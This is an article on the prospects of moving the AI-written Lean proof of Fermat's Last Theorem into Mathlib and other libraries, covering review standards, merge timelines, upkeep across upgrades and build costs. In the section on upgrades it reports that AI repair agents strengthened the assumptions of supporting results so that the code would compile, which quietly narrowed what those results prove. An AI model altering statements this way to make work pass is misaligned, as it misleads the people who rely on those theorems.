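| One definition per concept, compatible with the rest of the library | Mixed. It uses Mathlib's cusp forms and Weierstrass curves but adds its own notions of modularity |
| Short proofs that survive changes elsewhere | About 19 lines per result, against 7 to 9 in Mathlib, with settings that hold each proof in place |
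| Names that follow the conventions | Mostly machine-made names |
| A summary at the top of every file | Anthropic removed the agents' comments |
| Small pull requests | One block of 13 million lines |
| A contributor who understands all of it | Nobody has read all of it |

Mathlib has a strict naming convention, in which a theorem's name usually describes its statement. For example, `Nat.pos_of_ne_zero` is the theorem that a natural number is positive if it isn't zero. Someone who knows the convention can often guess a theorem's name without searching for it.

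Short proofs can also be fragile. This one works, but a Mathlib reviewer would probably ask for a change:

```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (h : a = b) : a + 0 = b := by
  simp
  rw [h]
```

Here `simp` simplifies the goal to a = b, and `rw [h]` then replaces a with b. If someone later adds a new rule to `simp`, the simplified goal may be different, and the next line fails. Baanen and colleagues describe a linter, an automatic code checker, that flags this pattern. The single line `simpa using h` can replace both lines and doesn't depend on the intermediate goal.

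Claude's agents instead dealt with this fragility by switching off simp lemmas in the boilerplate. This works for a proof that only has to keep compiling, but contributors to a shared library want each new simp lemma to help in as many files as possible.

Another Mathlib linter flags a computation limit raised for a whole file, because this usually indicates a deeper problem. In the Fermat code, the general limit is 20 times Lean's default. Every project that uses Mathlib also gets its linters, so a reader can try such checks on a copy of any file. Adding `#lint` as the last line runs one set of them on that file's declarations.

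### Rules on AI-written code and AI reviews

Mathlib allows AI-written code, but contributors must say in the pull request which tools they used and how, because reviewers look for different mistakes in machine-written code. Contributors must also understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for it. The Lean community warns that otherwise a pull request can have negative value, because it leaves the real work to others.

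According to a March 2026 assessment in the guide, code written by AI also falls far short of the library's standards, and bringing it up to them requires someone who can write Lean by hand. AI systems have improved since then, and the Fermat run came five months later. But Anthropic's own assessment in September suggests that this code still fell short.

The rule about vouching may be the hardest to satisfy. People wrote only one line of Lean during the run, so whoever proposes a file from the repository will first have to learn what it does and why the agents chose its definitions.

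The guide has no rule on AI reviews. Anyone may review a pull request, but only a maintainer can give final approval. According to The Next Web, Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, says the library doesn't currently accept AI reviews. He also says reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-generated code because most such submissions are poor. Claude's agents could approve one another's statements during the run, but Mathlib's process has no equivalent step.

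AI may still take over some of the routine work. In February 2026, Joseph Myers suggested giving AI systems detailed instructions for the mechanical parts of a review, as Linux kernel developers have done. Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, replied with a link to a tool for this purpose. A contributor could use such a tool before submitting, which would save reviewers time and still leave the decision to them.

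### Reviewers and the queue

In October 2025, Mathlib had about 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, 26 of whom were maintainers who could accept code, according to Rothgang. Many of them are volunteers or work on Mathlib as a side project. Rothgang writes in the slides that Mathlib has "a review bottleneck".

The number of open pull requests has grown quickly. Baanen and colleagues gave about 1,500 in August 2025, and the Lean community gave just under 2,000 in September 2025. A rise of nearly 500 in a month is suspiciously large, so the first figure may be older than the paper or leave something out. In September 2026, The Next Web reported around 3,000, with more than 600 active in the review queue. No other published source gives these two figures, but they fit the trend. A blog post, *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* by thequantummilkman, attributes part of the increase to AI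 coding tools.

A reader with GitHub's command-line tool can get today's total:

```
gh api 'search/issues?q=repo:leanprover-community/mathlib4+is:pr+is:open' \
  --jq .total_count
```

To find out how many are waiting for a reviewer, the place to look is the Lean community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard*.

If the figures of 3,000 open pull requests and 600 awaiting review are both right, about four in five open pull requests are not waiting for a reviewer. They may be unfinished, in conflict with newer code, blocked by another pull request or waiting for their author to respond to comments.

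On their own, 600 pull requests would be manageable. Rothgang counts 4,986 merged pull requests and finds that a reviewer approved a third of them before a maintainer did. Baanen and colleagues give the same share for "the last year", so the 4,986 probably cover about a year. At that rate, 600 pull requests are about six weeks of work, which is consistent with the guide's promise of a review within a few weeks. A large batch of machine-written code would quickly lengthen that wait.

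### How long merging would take

Mathlib grew by about 430,000 lines in the 13 months to September 2026, or roughly 400,000 a year. The rate is lower over a longer period. Rothgang gives 140,000 lines for 2020 and about 2 million for October 2025, so Mathlib grew by about 320,000 lines a year if the first figure is from the start of 2020. The table shows how many years the Fermat code would take at each rate.

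| What people merge | Lines | Years at 400,000 | Years at 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except boilerplate | 10.5 million | 26 | 33 |
| The same without verbatim copies | just under 8 million | 20 | 25 |
| The estimate for Mathlib's density and no repeated statements | 2.9 million | 7 | 9 |

These figures assume that Mathlib would accept nothing else during those years. If the Fermat code made up a tenth of the library's growth, which would still be a lot for one theorem, the figure in the first row would rise to more than 260 years.

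Mathlib merges 5,000 pull requests a year and grows by 400,000 lines, so the average pull request adds 80 lines, net of deletions. At that rate, the 10.5 million lines would need about 130,000 pull requests.

These figures are only an illustration, because nobody would merge the code line by line. A lemma that appears in more than 300 files would go in once, or not at all if Mathlib already has it. A theorem about Frey packages would not go in, since nobody could apply it to anything else. Where the agents proved three special cases of a theorem, a Mathlib contributor would try to prove the general version and derive all three from it.

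The relevant length is therefore that of the code someone would write as a replacement, which could be far shorter. The rewritten version of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 has 112,827 lines, about as many as Mathlib gains in three and a half months. But that rewrite didn't have to meet Mathlib's standards, and a shorter proof can still have narrow statements and awkward definitions.

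Mathlib also has to merge each result after the ones it depends on, and more reviewers would not remove that limit. A pull request that depends on an unmerged one gets the label "blocked-by-other-PR" and doesn't appear in the review queue. If a theorem depends on a chain of 50 pull requests and each takes three weeks, the last one is merged after almost three years. Nobody has published the depth of the Fermat proof's dependency graph, but it is unlikely to be shallow, because the main theorems depend on modular curves, their Jacobians and Hecke algebras.

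### Extracting one result

More realistically, someone could take one definition or theorem, look for its most useful general form and rewrite it for Mathlib. The old code would then mainly be a guide and evidence that the result can be proved from what is available in Lean.

The lemma about the largest eigenvalue, from the sensitivity project on Prove2Me, shows how much a result can change on its way into Mathlib. The lemma is that, for a graph and a matching symmetric matrix A with entries −1, 0 and 1, some vertex's number of neighbours is at least the largest eigenvalue of A.

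To generalize it, one asks which assumptions the argument really needs. It doesn't need the graph, the symmetry or the restriction to three values. For any square matrix and any eigenvalue λ, the same argument shows that there is a row v with

|λ − A_vv| ≤ Σ |A_vu|, where the sum is over all u other than v.

This is Gershgorin's circle theorem, which is already in Mathlib as `eigenvalue_mem_ball`. Moving A_vv to the other side recovers the lemma, because |λ| is then at most the sum of all |A_vu| in row v, and each neighbour of v contributes at most 1 to this sum. A Mathlib reviewer would probably ask for a short corollary at most. The agent's file was a good proof of the card, but it contains almost no new mathematics.

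Lean's search tools can miss such a case. Rothgang lists several of these tools, including `exact?`, which looks for a theorem that closes the current goal, and Loogle, which searches by the form of a statement. The tools work best when the library has nearly the same statement. Recognising a special case of a theorem about different objects usually takes someone who knows the subject, which is one reason contributors should ask on Lean's chat server before they start.

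Definitions need more work than theorems. Mathlib's contributors expect a definition to come with an API, the basic lemmas that let other people use it without looking inside. For `IsModular`, one of the first would be that modularity doesn't depend on the chosen equation of the curve. This isn't obvious with the released definition, because it skips primes that are bad for one equation but good for another. At such a prime, the coefficient of the modular form might not match the second equation. One fix is to multiply the level by that prime, so that the definition skips it for the second equation too, but then the proof has to construct a suitable eigenform of the higher level.

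Another basic lemma would be that a curve isogenous to a modular one is also modular. The Fermat proof can do without either lemma if the agents always used the equation they needed. A reviewer might also ask for the conductor instead of an arbitrary level, or for a different definition altogether.

The rewritten code then goes into a pull request. The guide recommends splitting large changes into small, self-contained pieces, and its label for easy pull requests is generally reserved for changes of up to 25 lines that add no definitions. Myers said in February that half the work on a pull request may come after it is opened. Chris Birkbeck had hoped that AI could bring code 50 or 60% of the way to Mathlib's standards, which by Myers's estimate is where a normal pull request starts.

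### Two precedents

The Liquid Tensor Experiment shows what can happen to a large project kept outside Mathlib. Its contributors kept a folder called `for_mathlib` for results of general interest and moved some of them into Mathlib. But they had written the code in Lean 3, and the year after they finished, Mathlib switched to Lean 4, which isn't compatible with Lean 3. According to Baanen and colleagues, Mathlib's contributors ported about a million lines in ten months with the help of a translation program. They left more than 5,000 notes about places where a faithful translation wasn't possible, and about 1,500 of these remained in August 2025.

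Whatever had reached Mathlib by then moved to Lean 4 with everything else. Code that was only in the experiment's own repository needed a separate translation or a rewrite. Mathlib today has a folder for condensed mathematics, which contains the definition of condensed sets and much of the theory around it. The experiment's famous main theorem isn't there. A reader who has built the Fermat code can look at the folder in the copy of Mathlib that Lean downloaded:

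```
ls .lake/packages/mathlib/Mathlib/Condensed
```

Baanen and colleagues warn that contributing to Mathlib "may become impossible" for a project that can't keep up with its changes. Claude's agents kept the Fermat code up to date in August by moving it to a new version of Lean. If nobody repeats this regularly, each file will become harder to extract.

Sphere packing is the closer precedent, because AI wrote the code. The problem is how densely equal balls can fill space, and Maryna Viazovska solved it in 8 dimensions using modular forms. Math Inc.'s Gauss completed the formal proof, building on a human project. Sidharth Hariharan, who worked on that project, calls the rework that followed "canonisation". The word fits well, because the proof was already valid and the work is to find the form of each definition and lemma that other projects should use.

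In both cases, people chose what to include, and the general theory was worth more to the library than the main theorem. For example, sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem both need modular forms.

Contributors can track this kind of work. Mathlib has labels for pull requests that come from seven outside projects, among them `sphere-packing`, `carleson` and `FLT`. Dillies (2026), in *upstreaming dashboard*, describes a script that some projects use to follow their own pull requests. Anyone can also list them directly, with the number of lines added and deleted:

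```
gh pr list -R leanprover-community/mathlib4 --label sphere-packing \
  --state all --limit 1000 --json title,additions,deletions
```

Pull requests with titles that start with "[Merged by Bors]" have been accepted. Bors is the program that merges code after a maintainer has approved it. Adding up the lines in a project's accepted pull requests gives a fair idea of how much of the project has reached Mathlib, although a single pull request often combines new code with changes to old code.

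### What is left for Buzzard's project

The `FLT` label is older than Anthropic's release and belongs to the Imperial College project, so a pull request with this label isn't evidence that anyone has submitted Claude's code. Neither Anthropic nor Buzzard mentions such a submission. Because contributors must declare their use of AI, a search for the repository's name should find most of them:

```
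gh search prs 'anthropics/fermats-last-theorem' \
  --repo leanprover-community/mathlib4
```

It would miss a contributor who rewrote a theorem and credited the source in other words.

Buzzard promised in his grant to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, not to prove it completely, and he writes on Xena that Anthropic's code goes much further. He still has to add fundamental objects from modern number theory to Mathlib through pull requests, and this work is under way. He also promised a "dynamic document" in which people can explore the modern proof, which is perhaps the most important promise in his view. He doubts that Anthropic will write one, and its code follows the older proof.

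Buzzard (2026) reports in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that he spent most of 2025 working with several collaborators to define a certain space of automorphic forms and prove that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he proved it because he wanted some of the concepts in the proof to reach Mathlib. The proof is finished, and the group has been moving its key definitions and results into the library.

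Claude also proved a finite-dimensionality theorem for automorphic forms, as a step towards Langlands–Tunnell, though it may not concern the same space as the theorem from Buzzard's group. Claude's theorem was one of 29,511 cards, and the agents moved on once Lean had accepted it, whereas Buzzard's group could start upstreaming once its proof was finished.

In December 2025, before the run, someone asked whether AI could speed up Buzzard's project. Buzzard (2025) replied in *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)* that filling in small lemmas wasn't the bottleneck, and that a clumsy AI proof ten times longer than necessary would be a step backwards because he would have to maintain it for years. He did want help with the big theorems that his project assumes. His example was `Mazur.lean`, a file containing a single assumption whose proof is a paper of about 100 pages.

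Eight months later, Claude's agents had proved a case of Mazur's theorem. Whether that proof could replace the assumption depends on how the file states the assumption. If the assumption covers all elliptic curves over the rational numbers, the released proof is too narrow. Buzzard's group would also have to import or rewrite the files the proof depends on, and maintain the result.

### Is strict review worth the wait?

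Ilin, who runs an archive with looser rules, blames strict human review for Mathlib's linear growth. Buzzard (2026), a Mathlib maintainer, makes a version of this complaint in *sloplib*, which describes an imagined copy of Mathlib that AI would extend and maintain without regard for quality. He wasn't proposing to build it, but he admitted that he had no coherent argument against it. He argued that AI can't solve problems in the Langlands programme, a large part of modern number theory, if nobody can state them in Lean, and that "current mathlib can't even state" them because "it moves too slowly".

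Lean catches false proofs, so the maintainers agree that this isn't the purpose of review. Baanen and colleagues defend review on the grounds that a concept can usually be defined correctly in several ways, with very different consequences for users. Review is also how newcomers learn to choose between such definitions.

A definition can be correct, and so pass Lean's kernel, yet slow down files all over Mathlib. For example, Mathlib used to have combined classes for structures with both an algebraic operation and an order, such as ordered commutative monoids. Each new kind of algebra or order multiplied the number of combinations Lean had to search through. Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the order, which cut the time for such searches by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster. Anne Baanen changed how Lean recognises objects that behave like functions, which reduced the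 work of building Mathlib by 19%.

Other participants in the *sloplib* discussion worried that excess length would compound. Myers argued that if AI-written proofs are ten times too long, there may be similar excess at every level, with ten times as many lemmas as necessary and ten slightly different copies of each larger piece. A proof with n levels would then be 10ⁿ times too long.

The Fermat code is a good test of this prediction, and it is much less bloated than predicted. Myers's formula gives a factor of 1,000 for three levels, but going by the estimate of 2.9 million lines, the code is four to five times longer than it has to be. The true factor is probably higher, because the estimate doesn't account for lemmas that a better plan would have avoided, but a proof whose waste compounded to a factor of 1,000 could hardly have been finished in eleven days. The August update is also evidence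 against the fear that such code must collapse when Lean changes, although it was only one update, and the agents that made it belonged to the company that had written the code.

The computing resources required are a stronger objection. Anne Baanen expected a library of this kind to need many powerful machines, and Bryan Wang asked whether mathematicians would still use it if it no longer ran on their own computers. The Fermat code as a whole already doesn't run on them. Matthew Ballard added that huge, clumsy proofs also make AI agents work less well, because they fill up the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once. If that is right, careful review helps AI agents too, and Claude's agents benefited from it whenever they used a theorem from Mathlib.

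Speed and quality can coexist if the unreviewed code stays in a separate repository. The contributors' guide recommends this for projects that want to move quickly, and the Fermat proof already does it. The difficulty is finding people to move the useful parts into Mathlib. Birkbeck pointed out in February that they might get little recognition, since others could say that an AI had already done the work.

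## Libraries that take machine-written proofs

Four projects accept AI-written Lean code that Mathlib's reviewers would probably send back. The Fermat code has been through one of them, Prove2Me, but nobody has reported submitting it to the other three.

| Project | What it is | How the code keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Lean Pool | An archive of separate, finished projects | AI agents repair it after each upgrade |
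| Tau Ceti | A connected library of basic mathematics on top of Mathlib, written by AI | AI workers repair it as Mathlib changes |
| Palomar Registry | A list of checked snapshots of other people's repositories | Authors submit new versions |
| Prove2Me | A platform of theorem cards and proofs | Each environment keeps its own versions of Lean and Mathlib |

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have made a more permissive proposal, which thequantummilkman discusses. Their "merely true" repository would take AI-written mathematics regardless of duplication, generality or documentation, as long as Lean accepts the proofs. The Fermat code would qualify as it is.

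### Would it qualify?

| Rule | Lean Pool | Tau Ceti | Palomar | Prove2Me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache-2.0 or MIT | Apache | Apache-2.0 or another approved one | None described |
| No `sorry`, no extra axioms | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| File and proof size | Probably fails | Fails | No limit in the template | No limit described |
| Banned settings | Fails | Fails | None in the template | None described |
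| Scope | Passes | General theory only | Passes | Passes |

A reader can check the licence and count the files that break the other rules:

```
gh repo view anthropics/fermats-last-theorem --json licenseInfo
git grep -l 'set_option' -- '*.lean' | wc -l
git ls-files -z '*.lean' | xargs -0 -n 1 wc -l | awk '$1 > 1250' | wc -l
```

The last two commands count the files that change Lean's settings and the files longer than 1,250 lines, Tau Ceti's limit for a new file.

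The licence also affects whether a repository appears in Reservoir, Lean's package index. Reservoir automatically lists public repositories that meet its *Inclusion criteria*, which include a recognised open-source licence, a file called `lake-manifest.json` in the top folder and at least two stars. The Fermat repository doesn't seem to be listed. It almost certainly has enough stars, so the licence or the manifest may be the reason, unless the index has missed it.

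### Lean Pool

Most of what is known about Lean Pool comes from Ilin's paper, which begins with a disclaimer that humans wrote a single page and AI produced almost all of the rest. The paper's figures come from build logs and source records, and Ilin takes responsibility for them, but they are self-reported by the project.

On 21 September 2026, the archive's 211 projects had 3,228,485 lines in total, about a quarter as many as the Fermat code. The archive was growing quickly. Reservoir's copy of the README from July lists 129 projects and 900,009 lines, and by late November Ilin's README listed 406 projects and 14,859,540 lines, more than the Fermat code.

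The README doesn't explain the jump of 11.6 million lines, and it is natural to wonder whether the Fermat code is part of it. Probably not. The increase is smaller than the 13 million lines that Anthropic released, although a version without boilerplate would fit. The README also says that building the whole archive takes about an hour and a half, far too little time for the Fermat code, unless that figure is out of date. OpenAI's October papers, 290 of which came with Lean code, are a more likely source. Each Lean Pool project has a card that names its original repository, so a search settles the question:

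```
gh repo clone LeanPool/lean-pool -- --depth 1
cd lean-pool
git grep -il 'anthropics/fermats-last-theorem'
```

Searching for "Fermat" alone would be misleading, because the archive contains *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes*, the project from which Claude took the small-exponent cases.

Lean Pool accepts only serious, complete formalizations of named results. Fermat's Last Theorem easily meets this condition. Buzzard notes on Xena that it was the last unformalized theorem on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems to formalize, a 20-year-old benchmark.

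The ban on `set_option` is a bigger problem. This command changes Lean's settings inside a file and is the usual way to raise the computation limit. About 11,700 of the Fermat files override the limit. Lean Pool also rejects workarounds for its limits, so moving the settings to another file wouldn't help. Agents would have to find faster proofs wherever a proof actually needs the higher limit.

Computing power would be an obstacle even if the code met every rule. In September, Lean Pool took an hour to build on a machine with 16 cores, using 14.3 hours of processor time and 20 gigabytes of memory. The Fermat build takes up to 563 hours of processor time. Adding it could have made each full build of the archive take about 40 times as much processor time, although the code was only four times as long. The machine in Ilin's measurements has 126 gigabytes of memory, less than the 150 that Asher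 gives as the minimum for the Fermat code.

It is also unclear who would review the statements. Lean Pool has used a language model to check whether a submission proves what its card claims. When this service reviewed the same pull request more than once, its verdicts agreed in 37 of 69 pairs of reviews, though the code or the reviewing model had sometimes changed between them. Fourteen of its reports covered only part of the submission. The service had been switched off by 21 September, and Ilin does not report how often its verdicts were right.

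### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is more like Mathlib. People write roadmaps of the mathematics to formalize, and AI systems write and review the code. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, is incubating it with the Mathlib Initiative. Tau Ceti had 1.46 million lines in September, and Reservoir's *TauCeti* page lists nine packages that build on it, including Lean Pool.

A pull request to Tau Ceti can add up to 3,000 lines. Submitting the proof's 10.5 million non-boilerplate lines would take at least 3,500 pull requests, compared with about 130,000 at the average size of a Mathlib pull request. But contributors may not open a pull request that builds on an unapproved one, so each layer of the proof could be submitted only after the layer below it was approved.

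Most of the code wouldn't pass review. The reviewing AI follows written criteria that include generality and reuse, and it must look for vacuous statements. Theorems about Frey packages are vacuous. The 106 files adapted from other people's projects would also be hard to reconcile with the rule that AI writes everything.

The general theory has a better chance of being accepted. Tau Ceti is meant for "foundational" mathematics, which its documentation describes roughly as what graduate students at a conference in the subject would know about. Modular curves, Hecke algebras and finite flat group schemes all qualify. The README suggests that people working on large projects send the foundations to Tau Ceti and publish the main result as a separate project that imports them. For the Fermat proof, this would leave the Frey curve arguments in Anthropic's repository and move the theory they rely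 on into Tau Ceti, where others could use it.

Someone would first have to write the roadmap. The roadmaps named in the README include reductive algebraic groups, knot Floer homology and a "Jacobian challenge", which is the closest of the three to Claude's work on modular curves. According to Chen and colleagues, every roadmap has to connect with material already in Mathlib or Tau Ceti, which favours starting with modular curves rather than Ribet's theorem.

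Tau Ceti's contributors don't submit its material to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may take and adapt whatever they like from it.

AINTLIB is a smaller library but covers more of the relevant number theory. It includes projects named for modular forms, Chebotarev's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes. Four Claude accounts maintain it. One coordinates the work and updates Mathlib, and workers take on tasks such as cleaning up a file, generalizing a theorem or breaking up a long proof, all of which Anthropic's Fermat proof needs.

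### Palomar

Palomar is the easiest of these projects for the Fermat proof to join, because it doesn't take over the code. According to the Lean FRO, Kim Morrison launched the registry in August 2026. Terence Tao introduces it in *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new, and explains that people who aren't experts in Lean find it hard to tell whether a repository proves what it is supposed to. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, he compares the registry to a preprint server for Lean proofs.

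An entry refers to one exact version of a repository. Submitters use the Palomar template to provide a short file with the statement, a file that connects the statement to the proof, and a description of the sources, the authors and the use of AI. Comparator and nanoda then check the proof. The statement may import only Lean, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and the computer science library CSLib, while the proof may use any code as long as the submitter specifies its exact version.

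The Fermat proof fits these rules well, since its statement needs only Mathlib and Anthropic has already run both checks. Nobody would have to reorganise the repository, because Palomar accepts a "thin wrapper", a small repository that contains the statement and points to a version of the proof elsewhere. A reader of the Fermat code could write one in an afternoon, but would need approval from someone responsible for the original to submit it.

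The main difficulty is that the check takes up to 300 gigabytes of memory. Palomar's template also uses fixed versions of both tools, whereas Anthropic ran a modified nanoda. The template requires a supported stable version of Lean, so an entry might need an upgrade first.

A listing would make the final theorem easier to trust and cite, but it wouldn't make the intermediate theorems any easier to use.

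### Prove2Me as a library

Chen and colleagues see Prove2Me as a library that grows as agents use it, because every proved card is available to later proofs. Its entry rules are the loosest of the four, and the 29,511 cards met them during the run. Anthropic doesn't say whether other people can access the cards.

If they can, a natural place to use them would be the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the open missions on Chen and colleagues' project page. The conjecture relates the rational points on an elliptic curve to its point counts modulo primes, and work on it relies heavily on modular curves.

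Because Prove2Me's environments are fixed, a proved card never breaks. But a mission in a newer environment can't import a card from an older one, so an agent would have to post the statement again and repair its proof. The other projects make such repairs as they upgrade, while Prove2Me leaves them to whoever wants to use an old theorem with new ones.

### What an upgrade breaks

Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and old proofs stop compiling. The Fermat code moved to Lean 4.33 in August, but the latest stable version is now 4.36.0, according to Reservoir. Projects often use older versions. Reservoir lists the repository with the Navier–Stokes code as using a release candidate of 4.34, and a well-known companion to Tao's analysis textbook as using a release candidate of 4.29.

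Lean Pool has the best record of what happens to code that is upgraded. For each upgrade, Ilin counts the projects that stopped compiling and the lines that agents and contributors then changed.

| Upgrade | Projects that broke | Share | Lines added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 44 of 59 | 75% | 25,583 |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 58 of 91 | 64% | 5,653 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 100 of 143 | 70% | 11,690 |
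| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 19 of 145 | 13% | 5,221 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 3 of 148 | 2% | 4,676 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 97 of 191 | 51% | 5,951 |

The version numbers are a poor guide to how much each upgrade broke. The last upgrade only went from a release candidate ("rc") to the finished version, but it broke half the archive. The line counts are better read as upper limits on the repairs, because they include cleanup in projects that still compiled.

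In that last upgrade, a program built every project with the new versions. It then gave each of the 97 broken projects to an AI agent, and 95 of these repair jobs succeeded. The other two projects, on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and on fundamental groups of graphs, needed more work. The archive as a whole also needed more work, because a repair that works for one project can still conflict with another project when everything is built together. Ilin didn't record how much money or human time any of this took.

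In some repairs, the agents also strengthened the assumptions of supporting results to get the code to compile, for example by requiring a function to be measurable. Those results now apply to fewer cases. In the Fermat code, comparator would catch any such change in the final statement, but someone who relies on an intermediate theorem would need to compare its statement before and after an upgrade.

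### From 211 projects to 13 million lines

The Fermat code is a single project with 60,000 files, so something in it will break at almost every upgrade. The shares in the table therefore don't apply to it, and the useful measure is how many of its files break.

Lean Pool had an average of 33 files per project in September. If each file had a 2% chance of breaking, independently of the others, the chance that a project of this size breaks would be

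1 − 0.98³³ ≈ 49%,

which is close to the share in the last upgrade. At the same rate, about 1,200 of the Fermat files would break. The same calculation gives about 40 files for the mildest upgrade in the table and about 2,400 for the worst, although the second figure is probably too low, since Lean Pool's projects were smaller at the time.

In the August update, agents had to repair 19% of the proof files individually. That is about 5,600 files, or 1,900 for each of the three new versions of Lean, which is surprisingly close to the first estimate given how crude that estimate is. Updating from Lean 4.33 to 4.36 might therefore take about as much work as the August update did.

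The actual amount could be more or less than this, because files don't break independently. If a Mathlib change breaks one of Claude's definitions, no file that imports it can compile until someone repairs the definition. A lemma that agents copied into 300 files can break in all of them, though the same repair may work each time.

The boilerplate protects proofs from new simp lemmas, but it presumably lists the rules it switches off by name, so renaming one of them in Mathlib would cause an error in every file that lists it. A search-and-replace fixes these errors. Such fixes may explain why the August update changed 26% of the proof files when only 19% needed individual repairs.

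Finally, the Fermat code hasn't passed Lean Pool's quality checks, which the code in Lean Pool had already passed. A proof that barely finishes within 2,000 times the normal computation limit may fail after a small change in Lean that wouldn't break an ordinary proof.

Upkeep is still possible. The agents finished the August update within two weeks of the run, and renting a machine for a full build is cheap. But somebody has to pay for the agents every few months, and Anthropic hasn't promised to. Tau Ceti's method would spread the work out. Every hour, its program looks for a recent version of Mathlib that builds, and workers repair whatever that version breaks before moving on to another. A project that takes six hours to build can't keep up with an hourly schedule, but it could follow a weekly one.

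### Shortening the code

To see what shorter code does to build time, Ilin rebuilt the whole of Lean Pool before and after each of the five changes that shortened it:

| Change | Lines removed | Build time in minutes | Memory in gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler proof searches | 511 | 5.30 → 5.25 | 15.6 → 15.6 |
| Library-wide compression | 45,217 | 16.11 → 15.59 | 26.1 → 26.9 |
| Golfing by a contributor | 12,515 | 21.83 → 23.01 | 25.9 → 24.6 |
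| Simpler certificates | 513 | 30.22 → 29.13 | 21.0 → 20.9 |
| Cheaper proofs throughout | 54,965 | 28.46 → 26.82 | 19.8 → 19.6 |

The two library-wide passes together removed about 100,000 lines but made the build only 3% and 6% faster. The golfed proofs took 5% longer to build than the originals, which can happen when a short command makes Lean search for something the longer proof spelled out. Each figure comes from a single run on a shared machine, so the smallest differences may be noise.

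Code length and build time are even less connected in individual projects. Agents cut the build time of a project on quantum parallel repetition from 142 seconds to 86 while removing only 32 lines. Another project's build became 21% faster even though its code grew by 31 lines.

Changing the imports may help the Fermat code more than shortening its proofs. Lean Pool's maintainers narrowed what each file imports and adopted Lean's module system, which lets a file hide its internal details from the files that import it. In a benchmark of these changes and some proof improvements, the memory used by the largest process fell from 12.6 to 2.9 gigabytes and computation fell by 17%. Lack of memory keeps most people from building the Fermat proof, so even part of that saving would matter.

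Nobody has announced a shorter version of the Fermat code, or any upgrade after the one in August. Models such as the one that Gu and colleagues trained to simplify proofs could work on one file at a time, but removing the copies would take a plan for the whole project. Two commands show whether someone has started:

```
git log --format='%as %s' -- lean-toolchain
gh api 'repos/anthropics/fermats-last-theorem/forks?sort=stargazers' \
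  --jq '.[].full_name'
```

In a full clone, the first lists every recorded change of Lean version. The second lists other people's copies of the repository, most popular first. An independent rewrite would be most likely to appear there.
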